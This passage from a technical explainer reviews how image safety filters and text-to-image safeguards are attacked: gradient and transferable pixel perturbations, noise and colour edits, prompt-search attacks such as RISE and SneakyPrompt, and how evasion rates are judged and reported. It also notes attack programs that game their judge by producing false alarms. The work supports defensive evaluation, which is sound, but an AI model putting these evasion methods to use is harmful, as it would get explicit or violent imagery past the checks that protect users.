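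None of this proves that a robust filter is impossible. Some theorems seem to say so, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues examine one that gives a lower bound on the chance that a correctly classified picture has a successful perturbation:

$$P\ge 1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi n\gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}$$

In this bound, n is the number of pixel values and γ is the average squared change. U measures how tightly the pictures of a class cluster, and equals 1 if they are spread evenly over all possible combinations of pixel values. For n = 150,528 and changes of 0.01, the bound is about 1 − U × 10<sup>−22</sup>, which is near certainty unless U is enormous. If all the pictures in a class had just 75 of their values confined to half the possible range, U would exceed 10<sup>22</sup>, and the bound would be negative and therefore uninformative.

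Real photographs are far more restricted than that, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the space real image classes occupy shrinks exponentially as resolution increases, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Perturbations still became easier to find at higher resolutions in their experiments, and the researchers leave open whether the cause is geometry or the design of neural networks.

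### What UnsafeBench measured

For each classifier, Qu and colleagues drew three random samples of 500 images it had classified correctly and altered them in four ways. One method added random noise. The other three were white-box attacks, which use the classifier's own gradients. FGSM (fast gradient sign method) changes the image once, in a direction calculated from the gradient. PGD (projected gradient descent) makes many smaller changes, recalculating the gradient each time and keeping the total change within a set limit. DeepFool estimates the nearest point at which the classification would change and moves the image towards it.

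The table gives the robust accuracy on real pictures, the share of correct verdicts that stayed correct. The last column is a recalculation that leaves out the random noise:

| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Published average | Average without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.413 | 0.217 |
| LAION's detector | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.001 | 0.423 | 0.507 | 0.342 |
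| Multi-headed classifier | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.001 | 0.321 | 0.507 | 0.343 |
| Q16 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.002 | 0.170 | 0.417 | 0.223 |
| NudeNet | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.092 | 0.299 | 0.066 |

The Stable Diffusion checker's published average robustness of 0.413 includes its score against random noise, which changed practically no verdicts for any classifier. That score contributes 0.25 of the 0.413, or about 60%. Without it, the average falls to 0.217.

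Even that figure overstates the classifiers' robustness, because an attacker can choose the most effective method. Anyone with the gradients needed for FGSM can also run PGD. Under PGD, robust accuracy was between 0.000 and 0.003 across all five classifiers, on both real and generated pictures. At most one or two pictures in a sample of 500 were still classified correctly.

If a picture survives DeepFool but not PGD, a successful perturbation exists within the budget, but DeepFool didn't find it. The 0.423 for LAION's detector therefore reflects the limits of the search method more than the strength of the detector. An evaluator who ran only FGSM could have reported that the multi-headed classifier resists 71% of attacks.

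Qu and colleagues conclude that classifiers built on large pretrained models are more robust than those trained from scratch. They base this partly on NudeNet, which has the lowest average score and is the only one of the five classifiers that doesn't use CLIP. Under FGSM, NudeNet scores much lower than the CLIP-based filters, at 0.105 against at least 0.497. Under PGD, there is no gap. Under DeepFool, the Stable Diffusion checker does worse than NudeNet, with 0.047 against 0.092 on real pictures and 0.069 against 0.082 on generated ones.

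Another problem with the comparison is that filters with the same encoder got very different results. The Stable Diffusion checker and LAION's detector both use ViT-L/14 embeddings, yet their DeepFool scores were 0.047 and 0.423. That gap is much larger than the one between NudeNet and the checker. It must come from how each filter processes the embeddings, perhaps because a trained head can return values so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient is too small to guide the search. NudeNet also differs from the others in its training images and labels. The data support a narrower claim, that CLIP-based filters often withstand a weak search better than NudeNet does. They give no reason to expect a CLIP filter to withstand a competent white-box attack. The broader claim also relies on higher scores from vision-language models, which are a different kind of system.

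Robust accuracy combines errors in both directions, since the samples contained safe and unsafe pictures. This hardly matters for PGD, which reversed almost every classification, but it matters a lot for FGSM. If 40% of a sample was unsafe, as in UnsafeBench as a whole, a robust accuracy of 0.603 could mean that nearly all the unsafe pictures got through or that none did. A service mainly concerned with evasion needs the robust accuracy for unsafe pictures alone.

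Altering pixels fooled the classifiers more often on generated pictures than on real ones. Under FGSM, the Stable Diffusion checker's robust accuracy was 0.603 on real pictures and 0.353 on generated ones, and the other four classifiers also did worse on generated pictures. Qu and colleagues found that classifiers tended to be less confident about generated pictures, which places those pictures closer to the decision boundary. Perturbations of the same size also raised the loss more on generated pictures. Lowering the threshold for flagging a picture as unsafe would make it harder to get unsafe pictures past the classifier, but it would also make harmless pictures easier to push over the threshold and cause more false alarms.

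### When visible noise is enough

Random noise had no effect in UnsafeBench because it was faint. The argument about cancelling applies to small changes, but heavy noise can destroy the textures and edges that a classifier relies on. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested this on the image moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. They applied noise, blur and simple colour changes to 1,000 pornographic pictures, without using any knowledge of the services' models. An alteration succeeded if a service flagged the original picture but accepted the altered one.

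A similarity score, on which 1 means identical, limited how much each picture could be altered. With a minimum similarity of 0.6, one kind of visible noise reversed 45.5% of Amazon's verdicts, 31.7% of Google's and 30.4% of OpenAI's. Without that limit, enough noise reversed all or nearly all of the OpenAI verdicts in the sample, depending on the kind of noise. This result is less worrying because a picture with that much noise may no longer show anything.

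The colour changes did less damage on average, but the services differed widely. The most effective change reversed 44.0% of Amazon's verdicts, 8.1% of OpenAI's and 6.3% of Google's. People can still recognise the content after such an edit. The gap between services suggests that Amazon's weakness is fixable, perhaps by training on edited copies.

Alecci and colleagues also tested OpenAI's service on the sexual, violent and self-harm pictures in UnsafeBench. The most effective colour change reversed 34.7% of the service's verdicts on them, about four times the share for the pornographic pictures, and self-harm was the most vulnerable category. Some of these reversals may have corrected mistakes, because the study used the service's original verdicts as its baseline. A harmless picture that the service first flagged and later accepted therefore counted as a successful attack. This should matter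 little for the pornographic sample, because the services had flagged 91% to 98% of it.

An operator can test its own filter with such edits in an afternoon, without gradients or special expertise, and should do so before any adversarial test. If making a picture grey or noisy often changes the filter's classification, ordinary users will run into the same problem by accident.

Adding faint random noise to the training pictures is unlikely to solve the problem of adversarial attacks. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) explains why a classifier can look stable and still be vulnerable. Typical pictures lie some distance from the boundary between two verdicts. In a space with so many dimensions, a random change almost never moves a picture towards that boundary, but an attacker can deliberately choose one that does. The study also found that training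 on noisy data reduced accuracy in high-dimensional settings by more than the small gain in robustness seemed to justify.

### Perturbations that transfer to other models

A service might try to prevent white-box attacks by replacing OpenAI's published encoder with a secret one. How much this helps depends on how well perturbations made against other encoders transfer to the secret one.

Huang and colleagues tested an extreme case of transfer, the universal perturbation. This is a single fixed pattern that changes a model's output on many different pictures, so nobody has to compute a new perturbation for each one. They computed such patterns on public CLIP encoders and added them to pictures given to nine other CLIP encoders, including five from OpenAI. None of the nine had played any part in computing the patterns. The table shows how success at disrupting classification depended on the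 number of source encoders:

| Source encoders available | Average success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% |
| 16 | 69.2% |
| 32 | 73.6% |
| 64 | 75.6% |

Success is the proportional loss of accuracy, so a success of 75.6% would cut an encoder's accuracy from 80% on clean pictures to about 20% on altered ones. The first 15 additional encoders raised success by 21 points, while going from 32 to 64 added only 2. An attacker therefore doesn't need a huge number of encoders, and each new public CLIP model slightly increases the number available. With patterns made from 64 encoders, success ranged from 57.1% to 97.8% across test collections.

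Models other than CLIP also share weaknesses with each other. In the same tests, an older pattern computed on three ordinary image classifiers, without any CLIP encoder, reached 50.8%. Replacing OpenAI's encoder with another therefore doesn't rule out transfer.

The patterns also affected models that use a CLIP encoder to describe pictures or answer questions about them. With 64 source encoders, performance fell by between 4.0% and 67.3%, depending on the model and task. LLaVA, which contains OpenAI's ViT-L/14, lost between 24.7% and 40.3%. These losses are mostly smaller than those for the encoders alone, but the patterns were not designed to disrupt such models.

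The source of the patterns is not fully clear. Many look like buildings mixed with nonsense text, although CLIP encoders associate them with unrelated things, such as cheese. Huang and colleagues found that encoders trained on satellite pictures produce patterns that look like those pictures. The weakness seems to come partly from the training data, which would help explain why encoders trained on similar web pictures share it.

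None of these experiments tested a safety filter, and the budget of 12/255, or 0.047, was almost five times the one in UnsafeBench. But a little geometry shows why the results matter for a concept list. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.25 to a forbidden concept, and a pattern moves its embedding in a direction unrelated to that concept. If the new embedding has a cosine similarity r to the old one, the concept score becomes

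$$0.25\times r$$

The score falls below a threshold of 0.19 once r is less than 0.76. The attacker doesn't need to know which concepts are on the list, because moving the embedding far enough in almost any direction lowers the score. Some patterns could also move pictures towards a forbidden concept and cause false alarms. An operator can test for both evasion and false alarms with the patterns that Huang and colleagues published for robustness testing.

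### Evidence from deployed services

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on commercial filters in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. They chose ten explicit pictures that two commercial detectors had flagged with average confidences of 99.5% and 98.4%. They made ten altered versions of each, using only public CLIP models and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Neither detector flagged any of the 100 altered pictures, and both labelled them neutral with an average confidence of about 91%.

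This is strong evidence that a company can't rely on keeping its model secret, but the 100 pictures came from only ten originals. If those ten were a random sample of the pictures these detectors flag, ten failures out of ten would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 74%. Because the wrong verdicts had high confidence, a service that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would never show them these pictures.

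The same study tested image editing with three generators, from OpenAI, Google and xAI. All three refused to edit any of the ten originals but accepted between 70% and 100% of the altered versions, depending on the generator and the type of alteration. The team confirmed by eye that the edited pictures kept the explicit content, so any check on the finished pictures must also have failed. The perturbation seems to have changed how the systems classified the request without changing what the generators drew.

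Older research often found transfer unreliable, and perturbations meant to make a model follow hidden instructions or drop its safety training still often fail on other models. But an attacker only needs to make a filter misperceive a picture to evade it. According to Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, perturbations that cause misperception transfer much more consistently, because different models represent basic visual features in similar ways.

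The method also had weaknesses that a defender can use. Pictures with prominent text needed a much larger budget, probably because the models could still recognize the words. A separate check that extracts text from uploads may therefore keep working when the main filter fails, at least for memes and forged documents. The perturbations left faint shapes that an attentive person could notice at high resolution, although a filter that shrinks pictures first might lose them.

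Shi, Zhang and colleagues found in *Mirage* (2026) that an attacker can also alter an upload so that a generator produces forbidden pictures that pass safety checkers whose internals the attacker doesn't know. One checker, a vision transformer that directly labels pictures as safe or unsafe, let through only about 18% to 28% of attempts to imitate a particular picture with Stable Diffusion 1.5 or XL. But it let through at least 90% of attempts when the target was a written description, so an operator shouldn't treat that type of checker as a general solution.

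### Setting up the pixel test

An evaluator should attack the whole filter, from the uploaded file to the verdict. A service usually receives pictures much larger than 224 by 224 pixels, shrinks them, and may compress them again. These steps can weaken a perturbation, and the test must include them to measure by how much. The evaluator should also save each altered picture as an ordinary image file and reload it before scoring. Otherwise the test may count perturbations as successful even though they disappear when the file format rounds the pixel values.

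The main result should be the share of pictures that survive every method tried. Suppose one method reverses the filter's verdicts on half the pictures and a second reverses those on the other half. Each method alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, and so does their average, but an attacker who tries both can reverse the verdict on every picture, so the share that survives both is 0%.

Testing several budgets helps reveal a faulty search. Among pictures the filter classified correctly, robust accuracy should be 100% at a budget of zero and fall towards zero as the budget becomes large enough to replace the picture. If it levels off at 40%, for example, the search has probably stopped working, and the evaluator should fix the search before reporting the filter as robust. This failure is a particular risk for heads whose outputs are nearly always close to 0 or 1.

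If the filter uses a public encoder, the white-box result is the relevant one. If the encoder is private, the evaluator should also compute perturbations on public models and see how many transfer to the filter. A low transfer rate is encouraging only if the evaluator used a varied set of source models, since Huang and colleagues got much better results with 16 encoders than with one. For categories where even test pictures are illegal, the evaluator can substitute a harmless concept, as with prompts, and measure, for example, how small a change stops the filter from detecting a bicycle.

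## Measuring how often the filter is really evaded

An evasion rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. Studies measure both numbers differently. Some count each prompt as an attempt, while others count each image. Many use an automatic judge to decide which attempts succeeded, most often NudeNet or one of a few CLIP-based classifiers. Other studies test these same classifiers as filters.

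### Filters used as judges

*FLIRT* (2023), an early project that used one language model to attack other systems, shows why it became common to judge attacks with classifiers. The team wanted to automate the whole process, so it used Q16 and NudeNet instead of human annotators. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) used the same two classifiers and added the Stable Diffusion checker itself as a third. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (2025) introduced an attack called RPG-RT, tested it against two CLIP-based image filters, and measured success with other automatic detectors.

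If a filter blocks 80 of 100 forbidden pictures and a study uses the same filter as its judge, the judge will also pass the other 20, and the study will report an evasion rate of zero. A different judge that also catches 80% of forbidden pictures, but whose errors are unrelated to the filter's, would flag 16 of the 20. A judge that shares a CLIP encoder with the filter would probably flag between 0 and 16. The judge's overall accuracy therefore matters less than its recall on the pictures that the filter passed.

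A judge can also make the measured evasion rate too high. Many attack programs are guided by the judge's score, so they come to produce whatever the judge flags, including harmless pictures that it flags by mistake.

The choice of classifier used to judge the images can change a result greatly. For a set of prompts about bias, *From Seed to Harvest* reports that NudeNet flagged 31.1% of the images, Q16 flagged 6.4% and the Stable Diffusion checker flagged 40.7%. NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion checker don't cover bias, so they must have flagged these images for nudity or by mistake.

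Some researchers deal with this by scoring the same pictures with a second judge. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) used NudeNet both to steer a generator away from nudity and to measure the result, and acknowledges that this could introduce bias. A second detector also ranked the method ahead of its competitors. For violence, the scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from Q16 had a correlation of 0.943 across different models and settings. This supports the ranking of the methods but does not confirm the rates, because a judge that always flags half as many pictures as another still correlates perfectly with it.

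In *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), switching from NudeNet to another detector lowered the success rate against a CLIP-based image filter from 98.95% to 84.21%, but raised the rate against a text classifier from 80.00% to 86.32%. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) rescored the pictures from its main tests, using NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for a wider set of harmful concepts. It points out that a difference in rankings can't show which judge is right about a particular picture, so a person has to look at it.

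### A bypass may produce nothing forbidden

The bypass rate is the share of attempts that the filter lets through, including prompts that lead to harmless pictures and should pass. In *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported this rate separately from two estimates of how often the picture was forbidden. They ran SneakyPrompt, an automated search from 2023, against DALL·E 3 with 40 requests, and it got past the safeguards in 73% of cases. An automatic classifier (NudeNet for sexual content, Q16 for everything else) found forbidden content in 40%, and a multimodal language model found it in 55%.

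In the same study, another attack got past the Stable Diffusion checker 98% of the time, and the classifier counted 68% as successes. These figures are averages over sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content. The checker has no concepts for non-sexual content, which explains much of the 68%.

Studies that agree on which pictures are forbidden can still report different evasion rates, because they can divide the misses by all prompts or only by the blocked and missed cases. OpenAI's September 2026 tests counted blocked and missed pictures separately, so both rates can be calculated. For violence, the faster of the two new generators and the previous version both showed an unsafe picture for 1.93% of prompts, but the safeguards blocked 12.2% of prompts with the new generator and 16.5% with the old one. Misses therefore made up about 14% of the blocked and missed cases for the new generator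 and 10% for the old one. The share of all prompts measures what users would see, while the share of blocked and missed cases is closer to how well the filters work. An outside tester usually can't calculate the latter, because the service doesn't reveal what it blocked.

### Comparing the judges with people

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the usual judges against about 1,300 generated pictures that members of their own team had labelled. The labels were weak or no violation, borderline, and explicit violation, and only explicit violations counted as successes. The team also built a calibrated judge by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that reads pictures and text, strict written criteria for each category. They revised the criteria after reviewing false positives in trial runs, then kept them fixed for the main comparisons. Gemini returned a score from 0 to 1, and 0.7 or more counted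 as a violation.

The table gives precision and then recall for nudity. Leonardo.ai is a commercial image service with weaker safeguards than the other three.

| Judge | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 | Leonardo.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with written criteria | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.91 | 0.87 / 0.76 |
| LAION's detector | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.28 / 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.95 |
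| Q16 | 0.27 / 0.57 | 0.80 / 0.19 | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0.58 / 0.87 |
| NudeNet | 0.67 / 0.08 | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.88 / 0.55 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.60 / 0.11 | 0.11 / 0.05 | 0.50 / 0.14 | 0.81 / 0.73 |
| *Violations among labelled pictures* | 53 of 189 | 21 of 64 | 22 of 87 | 137 of 258 |

People found violations in 28% of the 189 DALL·E 3 pictures. A study that relied on a single classifier instead would have reported 3% with NudeNet, 5% with the Stable Diffusion checker, 13% with LAION's detector, 29% with Gemini and about 59% with Q16. LAION's detector flagged 24 pictures, 6 of which were violations. Picking 24 pictures at random would have found about 7.

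These pictures are much harder to classify than ordinary traffic because they came from attacks on services that had already filtered them. The DALL·E 3 sample is mostly what was left after OpenAI's safeguards removed the obvious cases. On pictures from Leonardo.ai, LAION's detector had an F1 of 0.80, practically the same as Gemini's 0.81. *Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) found that, on pictures from open generators, NudeNet missed 4.4% to 14.4% of the explicit ones and the Stable Diffusion checker missed at most 6%. On the DALL·E 3 pictures, NudeNet missed 92% and the Stable Diffusion checker missed 89%.

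The low recall still matters to anyone adding a CLIP filter as a backup. At the threshold in this test, LAION's detector would have stopped only 6 of the 53 violations that got past DALL·E 3's own safeguards.

The comparison somewhat favours Gemini. Kharlapenko and colleagues chose its threshold using human labels, but kept the other judges at the thresholds from earlier papers. They also selected the main set of nudity pictures partly by Gemini's score and included extra high-scoring ones. Violations that Gemini scored low are therefore probably underrepresented, which would make its recall look too high. LAION's detector found 6 of 53 violations on DALL·E 3, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its recall of 5% to 23%. On GPT-Image-2 it found 12 of 21, which gives an interval of 37% to 76%. The detector clearly did better on the second service, but the samples are too small for the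 exact figures to be reliable.

Gemini's results also depend heavily on the threshold. On a set of 582 sexual-content pictures, raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 increased precision from 0.70 to 0.95 but cut recall from 0.84 to 0.39. GPT-4.1, another judge, refused to score 242 of the pictures, and a study that dropped refusals could lose many of the most explicit ones. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (2026) found that classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini misclassified 4.1% to 36% of the nude and sexual pictures in its collection.

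Judging images is even harder for categories other than nudity. On violent content from DALL·E 3, Q16 caught all 25 violations but flagged about 104 of the 130 images. Gemini caught 84% of the violations, and roughly half of its flags were correct. Annotator agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and only 0.24 for hate, which makes many of the labels uncertain too.

### How earlier success rates shrank

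Kharlapenko and colleagues then reproduced three attacks that learn from a judge's verdicts, and scored the resulting pictures again with the calibrated judge:

| Attack | Original judge | Success by that judge | Success by the calibrated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven red-teaming | Falconsai, a classifier for explicit pictures | 100% | 0% |
| FGPI-style training | classifier in the team's own test system | 55 of 75 prompts (73%) | 5 of 75 prompts (7%) |
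| RPG-RT on DALL·E 3 | NudeNet | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 of 990 pictures (0.3%) |

In the first row, the attack program had learned to produce pictures that Falconsai flagged but that did not meet the criteria for nudity, because the original judge rewarded it for these false alarms. The method could find real violations when the team trained it with the calibrated judge instead, reaching 13.0% against an open generator with a lenient filter.

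The fall from 52% to 0.3% in the last row is exaggerated because the first figure is a share of prompts and the second is a share of pictures. Three pictures can come from at most 3 of the 33 prompts, so the calibrated success rate per prompt could be as high as 9%. Changing the judge accounts for the drop from 52% to 9% or less, and counting pictures instead of prompts accounts for the rest.

SneakyPrompt's success rate was 0% on DALL·E 3, compared with the 57% originally reported on DALL·E 2. The choice of judge can't explain the zero, since NudeNet and the human annotators both found no successful attacks. DALL·E 3's safeguards are probably stronger, because the attack still reached 100% on an older open model by SneakyPrompt's own measure. With only about 200 prompts, the true rate on DALL·E 3 could still be as high as roughly 1.5%.

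That seems to contradict the 40% and 55% that Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported for SneakyPrompt on the same service, but without results for each category, nobody can tell whether the two studies really disagree. Only 10 of their 40 requests were sexual. Q16 was the classifier for the other 30, which covered three categories where it tends to flag far too much. The 16 successes it contributed to could all have been among those 30 requests, and so could the multimodal model's 22.

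Two other attacks that had reached over 90% on open models also scored 0% on DALL·E 3. However, Kharlapenko and colleagues describe their reproductions of all these attacks as "best effort". They had no code for FGPI and lacked the original test prompts for RPG-RT, whose reported success rate on DALL·E 3 was 31%. Services also change their safeguards over time, so a low rate in 2026 doesn't prove that an earlier measurement was wrong.

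### What RISE measured on current services

RISE, the attack that Kharlapenko and colleagues developed, searches automatically for prompts that get past a service's safeguards. It sends each prompt three times, and the prompt counts as a success if at least one of the three pictures shows explicit nudity. After an initial search, RISE reused its best results in a second run with these success rates:

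| Service | Flagged by the calibrated judge | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.1% | 3.3% |

Human reviewers rejected between 35% and 45% of the prompts that the calibrated judge had counted as successes. The review seems to have covered only pictures that Gemini flagged, so any violations Gemini missed would make the true evasion rates higher. The rates also apply to an attacker who has already done the search. During the search, the confirmed rates were 5.2%, 5.7% and 1.5%.

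Infobae and Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* both wrongly reported that the attack had succeeded in about 13% of attempts. That figure is for DALL·E 3 alone, and it is the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in three attempts. If each successful prompt produced one forbidden picture, the rate per picture would be 4.4%. It would reach 13.3% only if all three pictures were forbidden for every successful prompt.

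For other categories, the team often multiplied the judge's success rate by its precision on a labelled sample instead of checking every flagged picture. This lowered the rate for graphic violence on Nano Banana 2 from 54.9% to 20.9%. The adjustment is rough because it applies a per-picture precision of 0.38 to a per-prompt success rate. If a prompt has two flagged pictures, each with an independent 38% chance of being a real violation, the chance that at least one is real is 62%.

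None of these companies has said that its filters use CLIP, so the 13% is not a failure rate for CLIP-based filters. The study's direct evidence about CLIP-based filters comes from the comparison of judges.

In October 2026 the team tested two newer generators. According to EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, which relays another outlet's report, the success rate was 20.7% on Nano Banana 2.1, up from 9.5% for its predecessor. It was 7.8% on GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, the faster of OpenAI's new generators, up from 3.3%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the increases if the new tests were about as large as the original ones, which had at most 500 prompts per service. The researchers suggested that more capable generators may follow unusual instructions better, or that the companies put capability ahead of safeguards. Watson notes that there is no proof of either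 explanation so far.

In OpenAI's own test, by contrast, 1.04% of sexual-content prompts led to an unsafe picture with Flare, compared with 2.07% with the previous version. These percentages fit 2 and 4 pictures from 193 prompts, and OpenAI found no significant difference. OpenAI also fixed its prompts in advance, whereas RISE adapts to the service it attacks, so Flare could do slightly better on OpenAI's prompts and still be easier for a persistent attacker to evade.

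*Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* reports that its rewritten prompts raised the chance of getting a sexual or nude picture from DALL·E 3 from 0 to over 50%, much higher than any of the figures above. The attack may be better, or the definition of success may be looser. Testing on a shared set of pictures with human labels would help settle the question.

Kharlapenko and colleagues work for White Circle, which sells software that checks what goes into and comes out of AI models (Fortune, 2026). The company gains if customers think built-in safeguards are weak, although its investors include OpenAI's head of developer experience, so not all its commercial ties favor that conclusion. Its staff also labelled the pictures, and it is withholding the successful prompts, for good reason. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the team lowered its own headline figure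 by nearly half through human review. But outside annotators should label a sample of the pictures before anyone treats the rates as settled.

### How to report an evasion rate

According to Infobae, Kharlapenko told reporters that there are no agreed minimum standards for this kind of test on image generators. Until there are, evaluators can make their results much more useful by publishing a few details that many papers leave out.

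Before the test, the evaluator should use the service's own policy to write down what counts as a violation, and whether that includes borderline cases such as partial nudity or a painted wound. If trial runs lead to changes in these criteria, the evaluator should freeze the final version and collect new pictures for the reported result.

At least two people should then label the pictures independently, without seeing the filter's decision or the automatic judge's score. The report should give their agreement for each category and explain how they resolved disagreements. If there are too many pictures to label, people can check everything the judge flagged plus a random sample of what it didn't flag, so that the result accounts for the judge's misses.

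The report should also give the exact denominator: how many different requests were tested, how many prompts were written for each request and how many pictures were generated from each prompt. Blocked attempts, refusals and technical errors need separate counts. If the attacker searched for good prompts first, the report should state how many attempts the search took and whether the final rate includes them.

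Suppose an evaluator sends 200 unrelated prompts to a service three times each. People label everything the service returns and find 24 forbidden pictures, which come from 18 different prompts. The success rate is 9.0% per prompt with three attempts (18/200) and 4.0% per attempt (24/600). Both rates are correct, and the report should give both.

The Wilson interval is a standard confidence interval that works well for small rates. For an observed rate p from n independent trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

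$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For an evasion rate of 9% measured on 200 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is 5.8% to 13.8%. Counting all 600 pictures, three per prompt, as separate tests would give 7.0% to 11.6%, which is too narrow because pictures from the same prompt are not independent tests of the filter. Kharlapenko and colleagues make the same point about their own results and publish no intervals for their main rates.

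Suppose people had checked only the flagged pictures and a sample of the rest. The judge flagged pictures from 30 prompts, and people confirmed violations for 18 of them. They then labelled all the pictures from 50 of the other 170 prompts and found one more prompt with a violation. The best estimate is that the judge missed about 3 of those 170 prompts, which raises the overall rate to 10.7%. But one in 50 is compatible with a true rate of 0.4% to 10.5%, or 1 to 18 missed prompts. With only 600 pictures, labelling all of them is worth the effort.

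Prompts can depend on each other too. If the 200 prompts are ten versions of each of 20 requests, one weakness in the filter could produce most of the successes. The evaluator can allow for this with a bootstrap, which means drawing 20 requests at random with replacement, keeping all the prompts for each one, recalculating the rate, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates gives the interval, which is usually wider than the Wilson interval. With only 20 requests it is still approximate, so adding new requests improves the estimate more than adding new versions of old ones.

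## Whether larger or adversarially trained encoders resist better

Most of the filters in the pixel tests use a CLIP encoder from 2021. Larger models cope better with visible changes such as blur, masks and odd colours, but size seems to give an encoder little protection against perturbations that an attacker computes from its gradients. The encoders that resist these perturbations were trained on perturbed images, which takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

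### What a larger encoder gains

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It used six kinds of visible change: random shifts in colour and brightness, two families of geometric masks, manipulations with everyday objects, standard corruptions such as blur, and artistic renderings of the same subjects. None of the changes used information about the model. The attack success rate was the share of images a model classified correctly before the change that it got wrong afterward, averaged over the six kinds.

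For a model with D training pictures and P parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the fitted success rates in percent were

$$55.5-3.16\log_{10}D\qquad\text{and}\qquad 141.2-13.4\log_{10}P$$

Ten times the data was therefore associated with a drop of about 3 percentage points, and ten times the model size with a drop of about 13. Larger models are usually also trained on more data, so the data formula includes some of the effect of size. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted data and size together, the benefit of ten times the data shrank to 0.46 points, while the benefit of ten times the size was still 12.5.

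The ViT-L/14 version of CLIP has about 428 million parameters by their count, and ViT-H/14 has about 986 million. The size formula predicts success rates of about 26% and 21% at these sizes, so switching to ViT-H/14 would prevent nearly one in five successful changes.

Most CLIP models did worse than the amount of their training data predicts. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the quality of pictures and captions collected from the web is the reason. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on only 142 million curated pictures and had a success rate of 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many pictures nearly matched it. For a given CLIP architecture, more data almost always helped, so a builder choosing between two CLIP models of the same size should still prefer the one trained on more data.

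These results provide little evidence about computed perturbations, which Zimmerli and colleagues left for future work. Blur does not depend on the model and is common in web photographs, so a model can learn to ignore it. An attacker computes a perturbation for a particular encoder, and ordinary training data contains nothing like it.

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues tested the 336-by-336-pixel version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14. It classified 76.6% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, but perturbations of at most 4/255 reduced its accuracy to 0% on ImageNet and on all 14 other datasets in the test.

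Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, got the same result with encoders of several sizes. They tested whether an encoder could pick which of two pictures looks more like a third, then perturbed the third picture. Four CLIP encoders, the largest being ViT-L/14, all fell to 0.0% accuracy at 4/255. A system that combines three encoders scored 0.5%. Scores this low could hide a small benefit from size, since a larger encoder might need a slightly larger perturbation. That benefit would be of little use to a filter's operator, because changes of 4/255 are already hard to see.

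### Training on perturbed pictures

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker's search, and 𝔼 is the average over the training pictures x with their correct answers y. For each batch of pictures, the training program computes perturbations that fool the current model, then adjusts the weights so that those perturbations no longer fool it. It has to compute new perturbations for every batch because the old ones may not work on the updated model.

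Adversarial training takes more compute than ordinary training because of its inner search for perturbations. If the search takes four gradient steps, each batch needs about five forward and backward passes through the model instead of one. Wang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training usually takes 5 to 10 times as much compute as ordinary training. Ordinary CLIP training already takes a lot of compute, so earlier projects briefly fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained encoder on perturbed ImageNet images.

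Two of these methods are TeCoA and FARE. TeCoA uses ImageNet's labels. It computes perturbations that make a picture match the wrong category name, then trains the image encoder to match it to the right one. FARE uses no labels. It keeps a copy of the original encoder, φ<sub>orig</sub>, and trains the new encoder φ to reduce

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\left\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\right\|^2$$

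This training moves the new encoder's embedding of a perturbed image towards the old encoder's embedding of the clean image. It suits an existing filter well because the filter's stored concept vectors and classifier heads should still roughly fit the new embeddings.

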